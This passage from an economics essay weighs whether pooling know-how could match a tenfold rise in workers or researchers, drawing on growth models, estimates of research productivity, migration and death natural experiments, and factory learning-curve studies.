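where L is the number of workers, ψ is how fast each one learns, and a is the labour cost of an invention. Ten times as many workers make growth ten times faster for good. Romer's 1990 model has the same feature, and the twentieth-century record counts against both. The more useful part of the formula is ψ. When research employs few workers, the second term in the denominator is small, and doubling the speed of learning does nearly as much for growth as doubling the population. As learning gets faster still, research employs more of the workforce and the benefit tails off. Sharing that made everyone learn faster could thus stand in for numbers, but only while there are enough inventions to learn from.

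### How know-how spreads

Arrow's and Young's models both assume that a lesson learned in one place is immediately available everywhere, which was not true for the laser builders Collins studied. Because of this assumption, pooling know-how has no effect in either model.

*Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2011) models an economy in which know-how spreads only from person to person. People meet at random, and someone who meets a more productive person can become more productive by learning from them. Each person divides their time between producing and looking for better ideas, and these choices determine both current output and the rate of growth. Left to themselves, people spend less time looking for ideas than an idealised planner would choose, because they do not count the benefit to those who will later learn from them.

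In a model like this, pooling know-how has the same effect as meeting everyone at once. Take five people who do the same job and produce 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 units a day. If they all learned to work like the best of them, average output would rise from 2 to 4. If they had been spending a tenth of their time learning from one another and could now spend it producing, output would rise by another 11%. The gain depends on how much people's output differs, and on how much of the difference comes from know-how rather than talent, equipment or luck. In an economy where people do different jobs, it also depends on how useful the know-how from one job is in another, which is the point Trammell raised doubts about.

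The gains from pooling would also end once everyone works like the best, because copying can raise productivity only while there is someone better to copy. Further progress would then have to come from new discoveries. Long-run growth in a model of pure copying therefore depends on a supply of better practices that never runs out. A tenfold population would instead add people who might discover something, but each person would not meet others more often, so a discovery would still take time to reach everyone.

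In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that specialisation is limited more often by the cost of coordinating specialists than by the size of the market, the limit Adam Smith had emphasised. The more narrowly people divide a job, the more of them have to understand one another, keep to their agreements and deliver on time. Workers therefore stop dividing the job when the next specialist would cost more to coordinate than the extra skill is worth.

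To apply this to Ho's question, suppose each member of a team of n specialists produces n^0.2, minus coordination costs of c × n. The best team size then depends on c, not on the economy's population. Ten times as many people would form ten times as many teams of the same size, with no gain in output per head. If c fell to a tenth of its value, the best team would be about 18 times larger and output per head would rise by 78%. The exponent of 0.2 is only an illustration, but the contrast between adding people and lowering coordination costs does not depend on it.

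Pooled know-how would ease some coordination problems but not others. Colleagues who already understood one another's work would need fewer explanations and meetings, but they might still shirk, hold out for better terms or want different things. In Epoch AI's transcript, Trammell similarly says that research teams cannot grow indefinitely because communication between brains is slow and people on a large project have only a faint idea of how their part fits in. Trammell also suspects that the world has not yet used all the specialisation its present population allows. However many natural philosophers there were, they would largely have duplicated one another's work until someone developed molecular biology. If so, a larger population brings gains from specialisation only after people invent the specialities.

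### How much pooling would match ten times the inputs

Suppose that pooling raises the productivity of everyone and everything by a factor m, once. In an economy that can build its own workers, this raises output immediately and also lets the economy build more workers from then on. A simple equation captures both effects:

growth of K per year = s × m × K^(1+ε)

Here K is the stock of machines and AI workers, s is the share of output that the economy invests, and ε is the degree of increasing returns, or the amount by which d + b exceeds 1. If nothing is in fixed supply, d is 1 and ε equals b, so 0.32 is a reasonable value. With any positive ε, growth accelerates until K reaches infinity after

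1 / (ε × s × m × K^ε) years,

where K is the stock at the start. No real economy would get there, but the date is a convenient measure of how quickly growth accelerates.

Multiplying K by ten divides the waiting time by 10^ε, and pooling divides it by m. The two are equally good at bringing the date forward if

m = 10^ε.

At ε = 0.32 this is 2.1, so pooling that made the economy a little more than twice as productive would contribute as much to acceleration as a tenfold increase in machines and AI workers. In Trammell's comparison of total output, pooling would have to make the economy ten times as productive to match that increase.

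Both answers are right, because they measure different things. At the break-even point the two economies grow at the same rate at every moment, but the pooled one always has a tenth of the output. If growth starts at 10% a year, the explosion comes after about 31 years without any change and after about 15 with either change. The pooled economy would need nearly eight years to build up the inputs the other had from the start, but its delay in reaching any given size shrinks as growth accelerates.

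The break-even figure depends heavily on ε:

| Degree of increasing returns (ε) | Gain from pooling that matches ten times the inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | any gain at all |
| 0.22 | 1.7 times |
| 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| 0.50 | 3.2 times |
| 1.00 | 10 times |

A value of 0.22 corresponds to an economy in which land and natural resources account for 10% of output. If ε is zero, growth does not explode. In that case, multiplying inputs by ten makes the economy larger without changing its growth rate, while pooling raises the growth rate for as long as its productivity gain lasts. Weak returns to scale therefore favour pooling. The tenfold threshold would apply to acceleration only if ε were 1, which is more than twice what the growth record supports.

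One of the formula's several generous assumptions favours the larger economy. Writing output as K^(1+ε) assumes that ideas respond to scale immediately, so productivity doubles as soon as K rises tenfold. In Arrow's model, people would first have to accumulate the experience. If they have to do so, and growth again starts from 10% a year, the explosion comes after about 17 years instead of 15, and pooling needs a gain of only 1.9 to match it.

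Other assumptions increase the estimated effect of pooling. In the formula, know-how spreads instantly and at no cost, and the gain applies to every activity, including making chips, robots and power stations. If pooling helped office work but not construction, K would grow little faster than before. The formula also assumes that output can buy more workers. If the workers were humans whose numbers did not respond to income, pooling would raise the level of output and speed up the accumulation of experience, but there would be no growth explosion for it to bring forward.

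The factor m represents a one-time gain, but Ho also asked what would happen if the sharing continued. Permanent sharing could raise ε, because each lesson would improve more people's work. If ε rose from 0.32 to 0.40 and growth again started at 10%, the explosion would come after 25 years instead of 31. A one-time gain of about 25% would bring it forward by the same amount.

Trammell and Korinek draw a similar distinction for research, using a model by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues in which each researcher can reach only part of what humanity knows. A tool that makes every researcher more productive by a fixed percentage has a level effect, while one that changes how a researcher's reach grows with the stock of ideas has a growth effect, because it slows the rate at which research gets harder. Trammell and Korinek suggest that online libraries and search engines may already have been tools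 of the second kind. However, the model works only if existing ideas make new ones easier to find on balance, and the most extensive study they cite found the opposite.

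## Research records and sudden changes in the number of researchers

Economists estimate λ/β, the degree of increasing returns to research, by comparing long records of research effort with long records of productivity. Their estimate of about 0.31 implies that ten times as many researchers would eventually double the level of technology. Both kinds of record rise smoothly for decades, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. But expulsions, wars and early deaths have sometimes changed the number of researchers suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how the research was going, and these events provide a partial check on the estimate.

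### What more research has bought

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For the whole US economy, they roughly estimate the number of researchers by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Dividing by earnings keeps a rise in scientists' pay from being counted as a rise in research.

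Computer chips are the clearest example. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Density grew steadily by about 35% a year, while research effort grew by about 7% a year. When growth is steady, λ/β is the growth rate of density divided by the growth rate of research effort, or about 5.

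The ratio is far lower for the economy as a whole. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use data from Bloom and his co-authors to calculate that US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors' central estimate of β is 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes the ratio 0.32.

The gap between 5 and 0.3 mostly reflects what each measure counts. Transistor density doubles routinely, whereas the productivity of a whole economy takes about half a century to double. The two are easier to compare in years. In the long run, a tenfold increase in researchers advances a technology by as much as it would otherwise have progressed in the time research effort normally takes to grow tenfold. That is about 34 years of progress for chips and 45 years for the US economy, and neither figure depends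 on λ or β separately.

### Why λ and β are hard to separate

The timing of the gain depends on λ as well as on the ratio. Estimating the two exponents separately requires periods in which research effort and technology moved differently. They rarely did in the US records, where the correlation between the two series is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues show that this correlation reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three independent observations for separating the exponents.

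The best fit is λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. Taken literally, a λ of 1.33 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but the margin of error also includes values close to zero. The estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise. If λ is positive, the ratio is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056.

Erdil and his co-authors could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect on productivity. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, the estimate of λ was negative in six. They concluded that the records give only weak support to the idea that more researchers drove US productivity growth, and that anyone who believes it needs other reasons. Two smooth trends cannot show whether research raised productivity,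 so this result is not evidence that research is useless.

Both series are also hard to measure. The right count of researchers might include people in other countries or neighbouring fields, and in a young field a narrow count grows much faster than a broad one. Bloom's team dropped a planned study of the falling price of light because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and they could not decide whose work to count. Productivity cannot be observed directly, and published estimates of its growth in China between 1978 and 2004 range from 3.6% a year to roughly zero, depending largely on which output figures the economists used.

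Other data suggest a lower λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates of how strongly the flow of new ideas responds to research effort, many based on patent counts. The estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85, and several studies of US patents find values between 0.12 and 0.34. Patents measure productivity imperfectly, so these estimates can't be read directly as values of λ, but they make a λ of 0.75 look fairly optimistic.

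A low λ would slow the gains considerably. If λ were 0.3 and λ/β were still 0.31, ten times as many researchers would at first raise the growth of technology from 1.25% to only 2.5% a year, instead of 7%. Technology would be 12% above its old trend after ten years and 32% above after thirty, compared with 39% and 73% at λ = 0.75. It would still eventually double relative to that trend, but pooling would need to raise productivity by only 12% to match the larger population's output per head in the first decade.

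### A million years of population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, looked for the effect of population size over a period in which the human population grew about 40,000-fold. His simplest model is a version of the loop between people, ideas and food that Davidson describes. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and the population grows to whatever size technology can feed, its growth rate should be proportional to its size.

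If that were exactly true, the last column of this table, which divides Kremer's growth rates by his population figures, would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71% |
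| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The fit is surprisingly good from the year 1000 until the 1960s, though the table omits some centuries of plague and war. The pattern breaks down after the 1960s because richer people had fewer children. The fit is poor before 1000. The figure for 5000 BCE is twenty times the figure for 1 CE, but estimates of ancient populations are so rough that this may mean little.

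The population record is only weak evidence about β. If ideas get harder to find, population growth should rise with population raised to the power λ − β × (land's share of output). Kremer works through a case where λ and β both equal 1. With land's share at one third, growth then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, which still fits the broad pattern. But with the β of 3.1 from modern US data, the power is about zero, and growth would never have sped up. If land's share is 10% instead, the power is about 0.7. Kremer calls one third a generous figure for land, so the population record and the modern data do not necessarily conflict. Still, either land's share in farming societies was below one third, or research returns used to be higher, or something besides the number of inventors sped up growth. Learning by doing is an obvious candidate for this other cause, since it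 predicts the same pattern.

Kremer also considers a population that jumps for some outside reason, as in Ho's thought experiment. Crowding would make people poorer, and poorer people might invent less. But with land's share at one third, total research would fall only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. The theory also doesn't imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. In Kremer's example, Belgium is richer than Zaire because it is better able to use technology from everywhere, not because it invented more.

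### Harder to find, or quicker to replace?

Bloom and his co-authors read the falling ratio of growth to research as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, think ideas are as easy to find as ever but lose their value sooner. They used census records of US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. In the early years, a firm that spent twice as much on research had about 0.7% higher productivity the next year. By the last decade, the difference was about 1.3%. Under a standard assumption about how fast research loses value, the return on an extra dollar of research rose from 8.8% to 23.5%.

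Firms should invest in research until the return matches the cost, so something must have raised the cost. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research had both fallen, which left obsolescence as the remaining possible cause. Firms need a higher return if a rival's product will soon replace theirs. To test this, Ando and his co-authors measured how much firms cut their own research when rivals did more. They inferred that the rate at which research loses its commercial value had risen from 12% to 32% a year. That increase shortens the time research takes to lose half its value from a little over five years to less than two.

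*There's more innovation than ever*, a popular account of this research in Schweizer Monat, reports that the number of breakfast cereals on sale rose from 160 in 1970 to 4,945 in 2012, and that the life cycle of electronic components has shortened by two thirds since 1970. It also reports that research has fallen from half of R&D in the 1960s to a quarter today, with development making up the rest.

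It is a plausible story, and I'd expect some of it to be true of consumer goods, but the estimates are shaky.

The standard errors are six to eight percentage points, and the estimated rate fell to 8% in the 1990s before rising. A firm's return on research also includes sales it takes from rivals, so higher returns for firms need not mean more ideas for the economy.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, reach a similar conclusion from patents. They matched patents to the records of all US private employers from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% towards the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that link did not weaken. The growth that firms'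 own patents could not account for declined. Fort and her co-authors suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas, but they note that patents cover only some ideas and that the others may have become harder to find.

This dispute does not change the overall ratio of 0.25 to 0.32, which measures what research effort yielded, whatever the cause. It does affect what the ratio means for Ho's question. If ideas are running out, that limits the gains from both extra researchers and better sharing. But if firms are learning less from each other, better sharing could help more than the past record suggests.

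### How much growth comes from research at all

All of these estimates of λ/β credit research with the whole of productivity growth. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that research accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US output per hour since 1988. The calculation goes as follows:

- Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, of which 0.8 points came from total factor productivity.
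- The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to research that private firms paid for.
- Public research is a much smaller budget with larger benefits to others. A 2023 study by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens credits it with a quarter of productivity growth, or another 0.2 points.
- Together that makes 0.4 points out of 1.9, or 21%.

More capital per worker explains about half of the 1.9%. The remainder, about 0.4 percentage points, covers better management, learning by doing, the spread of know-how and anything else. As a check, Erdil and Barnett point out that the United States spends about five times as much on capital as on private research, which matches the ratio of their contributions to growth.

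The most serious weakness is the treatment of capital. In standard growth models, better technology makes further investment worthwhile, so some of the growth that accountants assign to capital is due to research. If capital earns a third of income and grows in step with technology, the contribution of research rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points, nearly a third of the total. The official figures may also miss many of the benefits of research to other firms and countries, which are hard to trace. Epoch AI accepts that possibility but doubts that the missing benefits could make research the main source of productivity growth, because productivity varies so much between places and periods for other reasons.

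Other critics object to using the past share to predict the effects of AI. Human researchers are few, take decades to train and can concentrate for only a few hours a day, so a technology that removed those limits might do far more for research than past budgets imply. This is a fair objection to the forecast, but it does not affect the historical accounting.

The remainder matters as much as the research share for the comparison with pooling. Growth of 0.4% a year for 34 years adds up to about 15%. If the accounting is right, American workers' combined gains from management, practice and the spread of know-how were therefore modest over a generation. This 15% is not an upper limit on what perfect sharing could achieve, because nothing like perfect sharing took place.

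### When researchers suddenly arrive or leave

When the number of researchers changes suddenly, research effort changes before technology does, which does not happen in the long records. The response in the first few years therefore depends mainly on λ.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and over 300 of them settled in the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart and specialised in different fields, so George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, could compare Americans whose fields the newcomers knew well with other American mathematicians. Those in the newcomers' fields went on to publish less, wrote fewer very highly cited papers and more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly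 made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

This seems to imply a short-run λ close to zero. But universities created few new posts for the newcomers, and journals have limited space, so the episode shows the effect of adding researchers when little else expands. Publications and citations also partly measure competition for attention. A population ten times as large, with ten times as many universities, would face less of this crowding, though its researchers might still duplicate work.

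In chemistry, by contrast, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) found an increase in patenting after researchers arrived. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, they studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, and found that US patents by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists. In case the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to boom, they repeated the analysis using the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they went, and again found a substantial increase.

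The gain came mostly from inventors new to those fields, since established inventors did not become noticeably more productive. Americans could read the papers of both groups of German chemists, so the difference suggests the émigrés brought something that was not in their publications, much as the laser builders had to visit a working laboratory. Some of the 31% gain may have been offset by losses in other fields, because a chemist who takes up a new subject usually leaves an old one.

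Waldinger has also studied the universities that the émigrés left. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933. Some mathematics departments lost more than half their members and others lost nobody, so they can be compared.

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany did not become less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones. By contrast, *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) estimates that a doctoral student in mathematics whose department's faculty were one standard deviation better was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. Know-how apparently passed from supervisor to student far more than between colleagues.

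The dismissals also did lasting damage. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares them with wartime bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. Bombed departments recovered, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. These are losses to particular departments and not to science as a whole, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad.

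### What a lost colleague knew

A scientist's death removes a researcher without adding one elsewhere, but all of the scientist's papers remain. If written work contained everything useful the scientist knew, surviving collaborators would lose little besides the scientist's labor.

*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell most for those who worked on the most similar topics, while working in the same place made less difference. This fits Waldinger's finding that nearby colleagues had little effect on one another.

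Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) found a larger effect among ordinary inventors. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, they used US tax and patent records to compare inventors whose co-inventor had died young with similar inventors whose co-inventor had not. Eight years after the death, the inventors who had lost a co-inventor had 15% fewer citation-weighted patents and earned 4% less. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, and Jaravel and his co-authors attribute most of it to experience partners had gained by working together.

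Eight years is long enough to find another collaborator, so a loss that lasts that long is good evidence that know-how went with the person. It is weaker evidence that pooling know-how is valuable, because some of what close partners know is how to work with each other, which would be of no use to anyone else. People also choose collaborators who know what they need, so the effect of losing one provides little evidence of the value of know-how from a million strangers.

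In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union after others emigrated. Those who lost a high-quality co-author became less productive, while those whose rivals in the same field left tended to benefit. Adding researchers therefore brings more competition as well as more know-how, whereas sharing tacit knowledge among existing researchers would in principle bring only the know-how.

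*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A dominant body of know-how can evidently keep other approaches out, and sharing it with every researcher might make that worse.

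### From small changes to a tenfold one

None of these events came close to multiplying the number of researchers by ten. The long records cover a larger range, and their estimates of λ/β translate into the following long-run gains in technology:

| Estimate | λ/β | Technology after a tenfold increase, as a multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, with λ set to 1 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Ratio of US growth rates, 1948–2014 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
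| Erdil and colleagues' best fit, if λ is positive | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| Research causes half of productivity growth, as Epoch AI calculates | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The range within two standard errors of the third estimate is 1.4 to 2.3. The last row leaves out what the larger population would learn from its extra production, which would make up some of the difference. In every row, the gain occurs once and takes decades to arrive. Without extra investment or crowding, output per head would rise by the same multiple.

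After the Second World War, West Germany's population as a whole grew by almost 20% when about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from eastern European countries settled there. The authorities sent many of them to rural areas, where more housing had survived. In *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (2022), Michael Peters found that counties that took in more expellees had larger populations, more manufacturing and higher income per head for decades afterwards. Peters used these differences to fit a growth model and estimated that the expellees raised West Germany's income per head by about 12% after 25 years.

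That is a large effect. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a 20% increase in researchers would raise technology by only about 3% in 25 years, and income per head by nearly 5% once investment had adjusted. But Peters's estimate includes more than the effect of research, because the newcomers also helped to turn farming districts into industrial ones, and West Germany could adopt technology that other countries already had. The national figure also depends on the model, since a comparison between counties cannot by itself show how much of one county's gain was another's loss. If the same relationship held up to a tenfold increase in population, income per head would rise about fourfold, but that growth could not all come from adopting technology that others had already developed.

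## Factory records of learning by doing

Factories are a good place to study learning by doing because managers routinely count units, hours and faults, so economists can compare costs with experience week by week.

### Wright's curve

T. P. Wright's 1936 rule, which helped inspire Arrow's growth model, is that the labour needed per airframe falls with the cube root of the number built. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes that Wright stated the rule for the average labour cost of all airframes built so far, not for the labour cost of the latest one.

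Suppose the first airframe takes 100,000 hours. The average then falls by 21% with each doubling of output, to about 79,000 hours after two airframes, 63,000 after four and 50,000 after eight. Each new airframe takes less time than the average so far. After 64 airframes, the average is 25,000 hours and the total is 1.6 million. The first eight took 400,000 hours in total, so the other 56 took about 21,000 each.

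At a constant production rate, each doubling of a plant's cumulative output takes twice as long as the last. A plant that makes ten airframes a month gets from its 10th to its 20th in one month but needs more than five years to get from its 640th to its 1,280th, though the average falls by 21% in both cases. At a hundred a month, the longer stretch takes about six months. A population ten times as large could speed up learning in this way, but only if a single plant does the extra work or separate plants share what they learn, because ten isolated plants making ten airframes a month each would move down the curve no faster than one.

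Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. Evidence from wartime shipyards later justified his caution.

### What shipyards learned, and what they bought

During the Second World War, American shipyards greatly reduced the labour needed to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to what workers and organisations had learned from production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that Peter Thompson re-examined the case in 2001 using better data on the yards' equipment. Thompson found that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning, and that labour productivity had improved mostly because the yards had more capital. If a yard installs a crane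 after its tenth ship, for example, later ships take less labour, and anyone who fits a curve only to ships built and hours worked will mistake the crane's effect for learning.

Jovanovic and Nyarko give a similar warning about new products in general. In the early stages, firms train workers, assign extra engineers and get new machines running, and this spending has lasting benefits that can look like free learning. The gains they attribute to experience range from a few percentage points in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes.

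Investment can't explain every productivity gain. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year, or about 35% in total, as Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) recount in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*.

*Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* (Thornton and Thompson, 2001) found that the shipyards owed much of their improvement to lessons from other yards, perhaps more than to their own experience. It also found that the externalities between yards were small. Small externalities can add up to a large total when other yards build many ships. If a ship built elsewhere teaches a yard's workers a tenth as much as one of their own, and other yards build twenty times as many ships, two-thirds of what the workers learn comes from outside.

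The size of the spillovers is uncertain. Lafond and colleagues say that Thornton and Thompson's result is sensitive to the measure of experience, and that an earlier study found only mild spillovers between yards. They also cite a 1945 study in which the pace of cost reduction varied more between yards than between ship types within a yard. That could reflect differences in management, in which case the slower yards had something to gain from the faster ones.

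### Memory chips

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how much firms learned from their own output and from other firms' output. They used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on seven generations of DRAM, a common type of memory chip.

In chip manufacturing, learning mostly means producing fewer faulty chips. Up to 90% of the chips from a new process can be faulty, and with experience the share can fall below 10%. If the cost of running the line stays the same, raising the usable share from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip by 89%. After that, better yields can reduce the cost only slightly, however many more chips the plant makes.

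Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an estimate of how buyers respond to price. Price alone is a poor measure of cost because the first firm to sell a new chip can charge far more than the chip costs to make, and competition then lowers the price even if nobody learns anything. In their model, cost is 44% of the price for a monopolist and 94% for a firm with a tenth of the market.

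With that correction, costs fell by an average of 20% for each doubling of experience. A firm learned more than three times as much from an extra chip of its own as from an extra chip made by another firm. But other firms together usually made so many more chips that they contributed more to a firm's experience than its own production did. Firms learned as readily from foreign firms as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others, contrary to a common belief at the time.

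The data do not show how knowledge passed between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or swapped information, and firms may have paid for some of the knowledge through joint ventures. The estimated spillover may therefore include deliberate sharing and knowledge that firms paid for.

Much less learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Experience with the previous generation made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases. When the 64K chip arrived, seven firms with no experience of making DRAMs entered the industry, and five firms left. Since product cycles lasted only three to five years, firms had little time to use what they had learned before much of it became obsolete.

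### What passed between shifts at a car plant

Levitt and colleagues followed nearly 200,000 cars through an American assembly plant over one production year. The company had just redesigned the car, reorganised the assembly line and introduced team-based work. Holidays and changes in demand affected the speed of the line, so the researchers measured learning by defects per car instead of cost.

Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10 by the end of the year. The early fall was fast because production expanded rapidly, with cumulative output rising a hundredfold in those eight weeks. Each doubling of cumulative output reduced defects by about 19%, close to Wright's figure. Independent inspections of finished cars showed a similar improvement, so workers had not just stopped reporting faults.

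Seven weeks after production began, the plant added another shift with new workers, who had spent one week watching the original workers. The new shift made slightly fewer defects than the original one from the outset, and its defect rate stayed 5% to 10% lower on average over the year. If the original workers had held most of the know-how themselves, the newcomers should have started with many more defects. The original shift's defects rose by roughly 15% while the new shift was starting up, perhaps because the plant moved staff or attention to the newcomers.

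Absences had little effect either. Levitt and colleagues estimated that keeping them at the low level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1%. They concluded that most of the know-how was in the plant's equipment and organisation, for example in adjusted tools and redesigned workstations. The stations with the most defects on one shift also tended to have the most on the other, which fits that explanation. The version published in 2013 adds that workers were nonetheless an important channel for learning.

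This complicates using learning by doing as a measure of tacit knowledge. Workers may notice a problem they can't fully describe, but once someone redesigns the station, the next worker benefits without knowing why. The plant had already pooled much of what its workers learned by building it into the line, so perfect sharing between the two shifts would have added little, although it might have helped another plant with a different line.

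New versions of the car brought back many of the defects. A second model, added 17 weeks after the first, began with fewer defects than the first had started with, but many more than the first had by then. It caught up after four weeks. A third model never caught up, even though it was a specialised version of the first. Over the last 12 weeks of the year it averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with 8 for the others. Its introduction also raised the first model's defects by almost 30% for a few weeks. Know-how could therefore pass more easily to new people doing the same work than to a different product made by the same people.

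### How much experience is lost

Experience may also fade. When Levitt and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated that the car plant lost 3% to 7% of its accumulated experience each week. Without new production, only 3% to 20% of its initial experience would have remained after 45 weeks.

At those rates, a plant with steady output would stop improving fairly soon, because it would lose experience as fast as it gained it. Its stock of experience would level off at 13 to 28 weeks' worth of production. A plant with ten times the output would have ten times the stock and would build most of it within a year, but it would lose the advantage within about a year of cutting production back.

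The estimate is shaky, however, because adding forgetting to the model hardly improved its fit to the data, and a simple time trend fit nearly as well. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner also found that experience decayed, but Lafond and colleagues list that study among those whose results became unstable when a time trend was added.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) uses better records from the wartime shipyards and finds that they forgot much less than earlier estimates implied, and possibly nothing. The records allowed Thompson to adjust for changes in the mix of ships. Without that adjustment, a yard that switches to a more difficult ship may appear to have forgotten how to build ships.

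### Experience or the passage of time?

None of these curves shows on its own whether costs fell because people accumulated experience or because technology improved for other reasons while production happened to be growing. Lower costs also lead to lower prices, which lead people to buy more, so the same correlation could appear because falling costs increased output.

Lafond and colleagues explain this with a model by William Nordhaus:

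cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here Z is cumulative output, b is the effect of experience and a is the rate at which costs fall for outside reasons. Suppose that b is zero, so nobody learns anything from production, and that costs fall by 5% a year because of research done elsewhere. Suppose also that demand grows by 5% a year on its own, and by another 1.5% for each 1% fall in price. Output then grows by about 12.5% a year and doubles every five and a half years. Costs fall by 24% in that time, so the factory's records would show a 24% learning rate even though none of the fall came from experience.

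The obvious remedy is to include a time trend and see what effect experience has beyond it. But when production grows steadily, experience rises almost in a straight line with time on a logarithmic scale, so the data can barely separate the two. Irwin and Klenow's estimates for memory chips illustrate the difficulty:

| Chip generation | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend |
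|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K, 5-volt | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The average falls only from 20% to 18%, which is somewhat reassuring. But the figure for any one chip deserves little weight, especially the figure for the 1M, where almost all of the effect of experience disappears.

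War production makes it easier to tell whether experience lowers costs. Between 1940 and 1942 US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold, and the armed forces ordered equipment because they needed it in battle, not because it had become cheaper. Output then levelled off and fell, so experience no longer followed a steady trend. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

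The Ford case is evidence against the idea that costs depend on the current rate of production. It does not by itself separate the effect of experience from that of time, because both kept increasing. Lafond and his co-authors therefore combined 152 monthly records of labour productivity for aircraft, ships and vehicles with early and late costs for 523 military products and ten series of contract prices. They attributed the fall in costs roughly equally to experience and to a general time trend, and the version published in 2022 reaches the same conclusion. The effect of experience varied widely between products.

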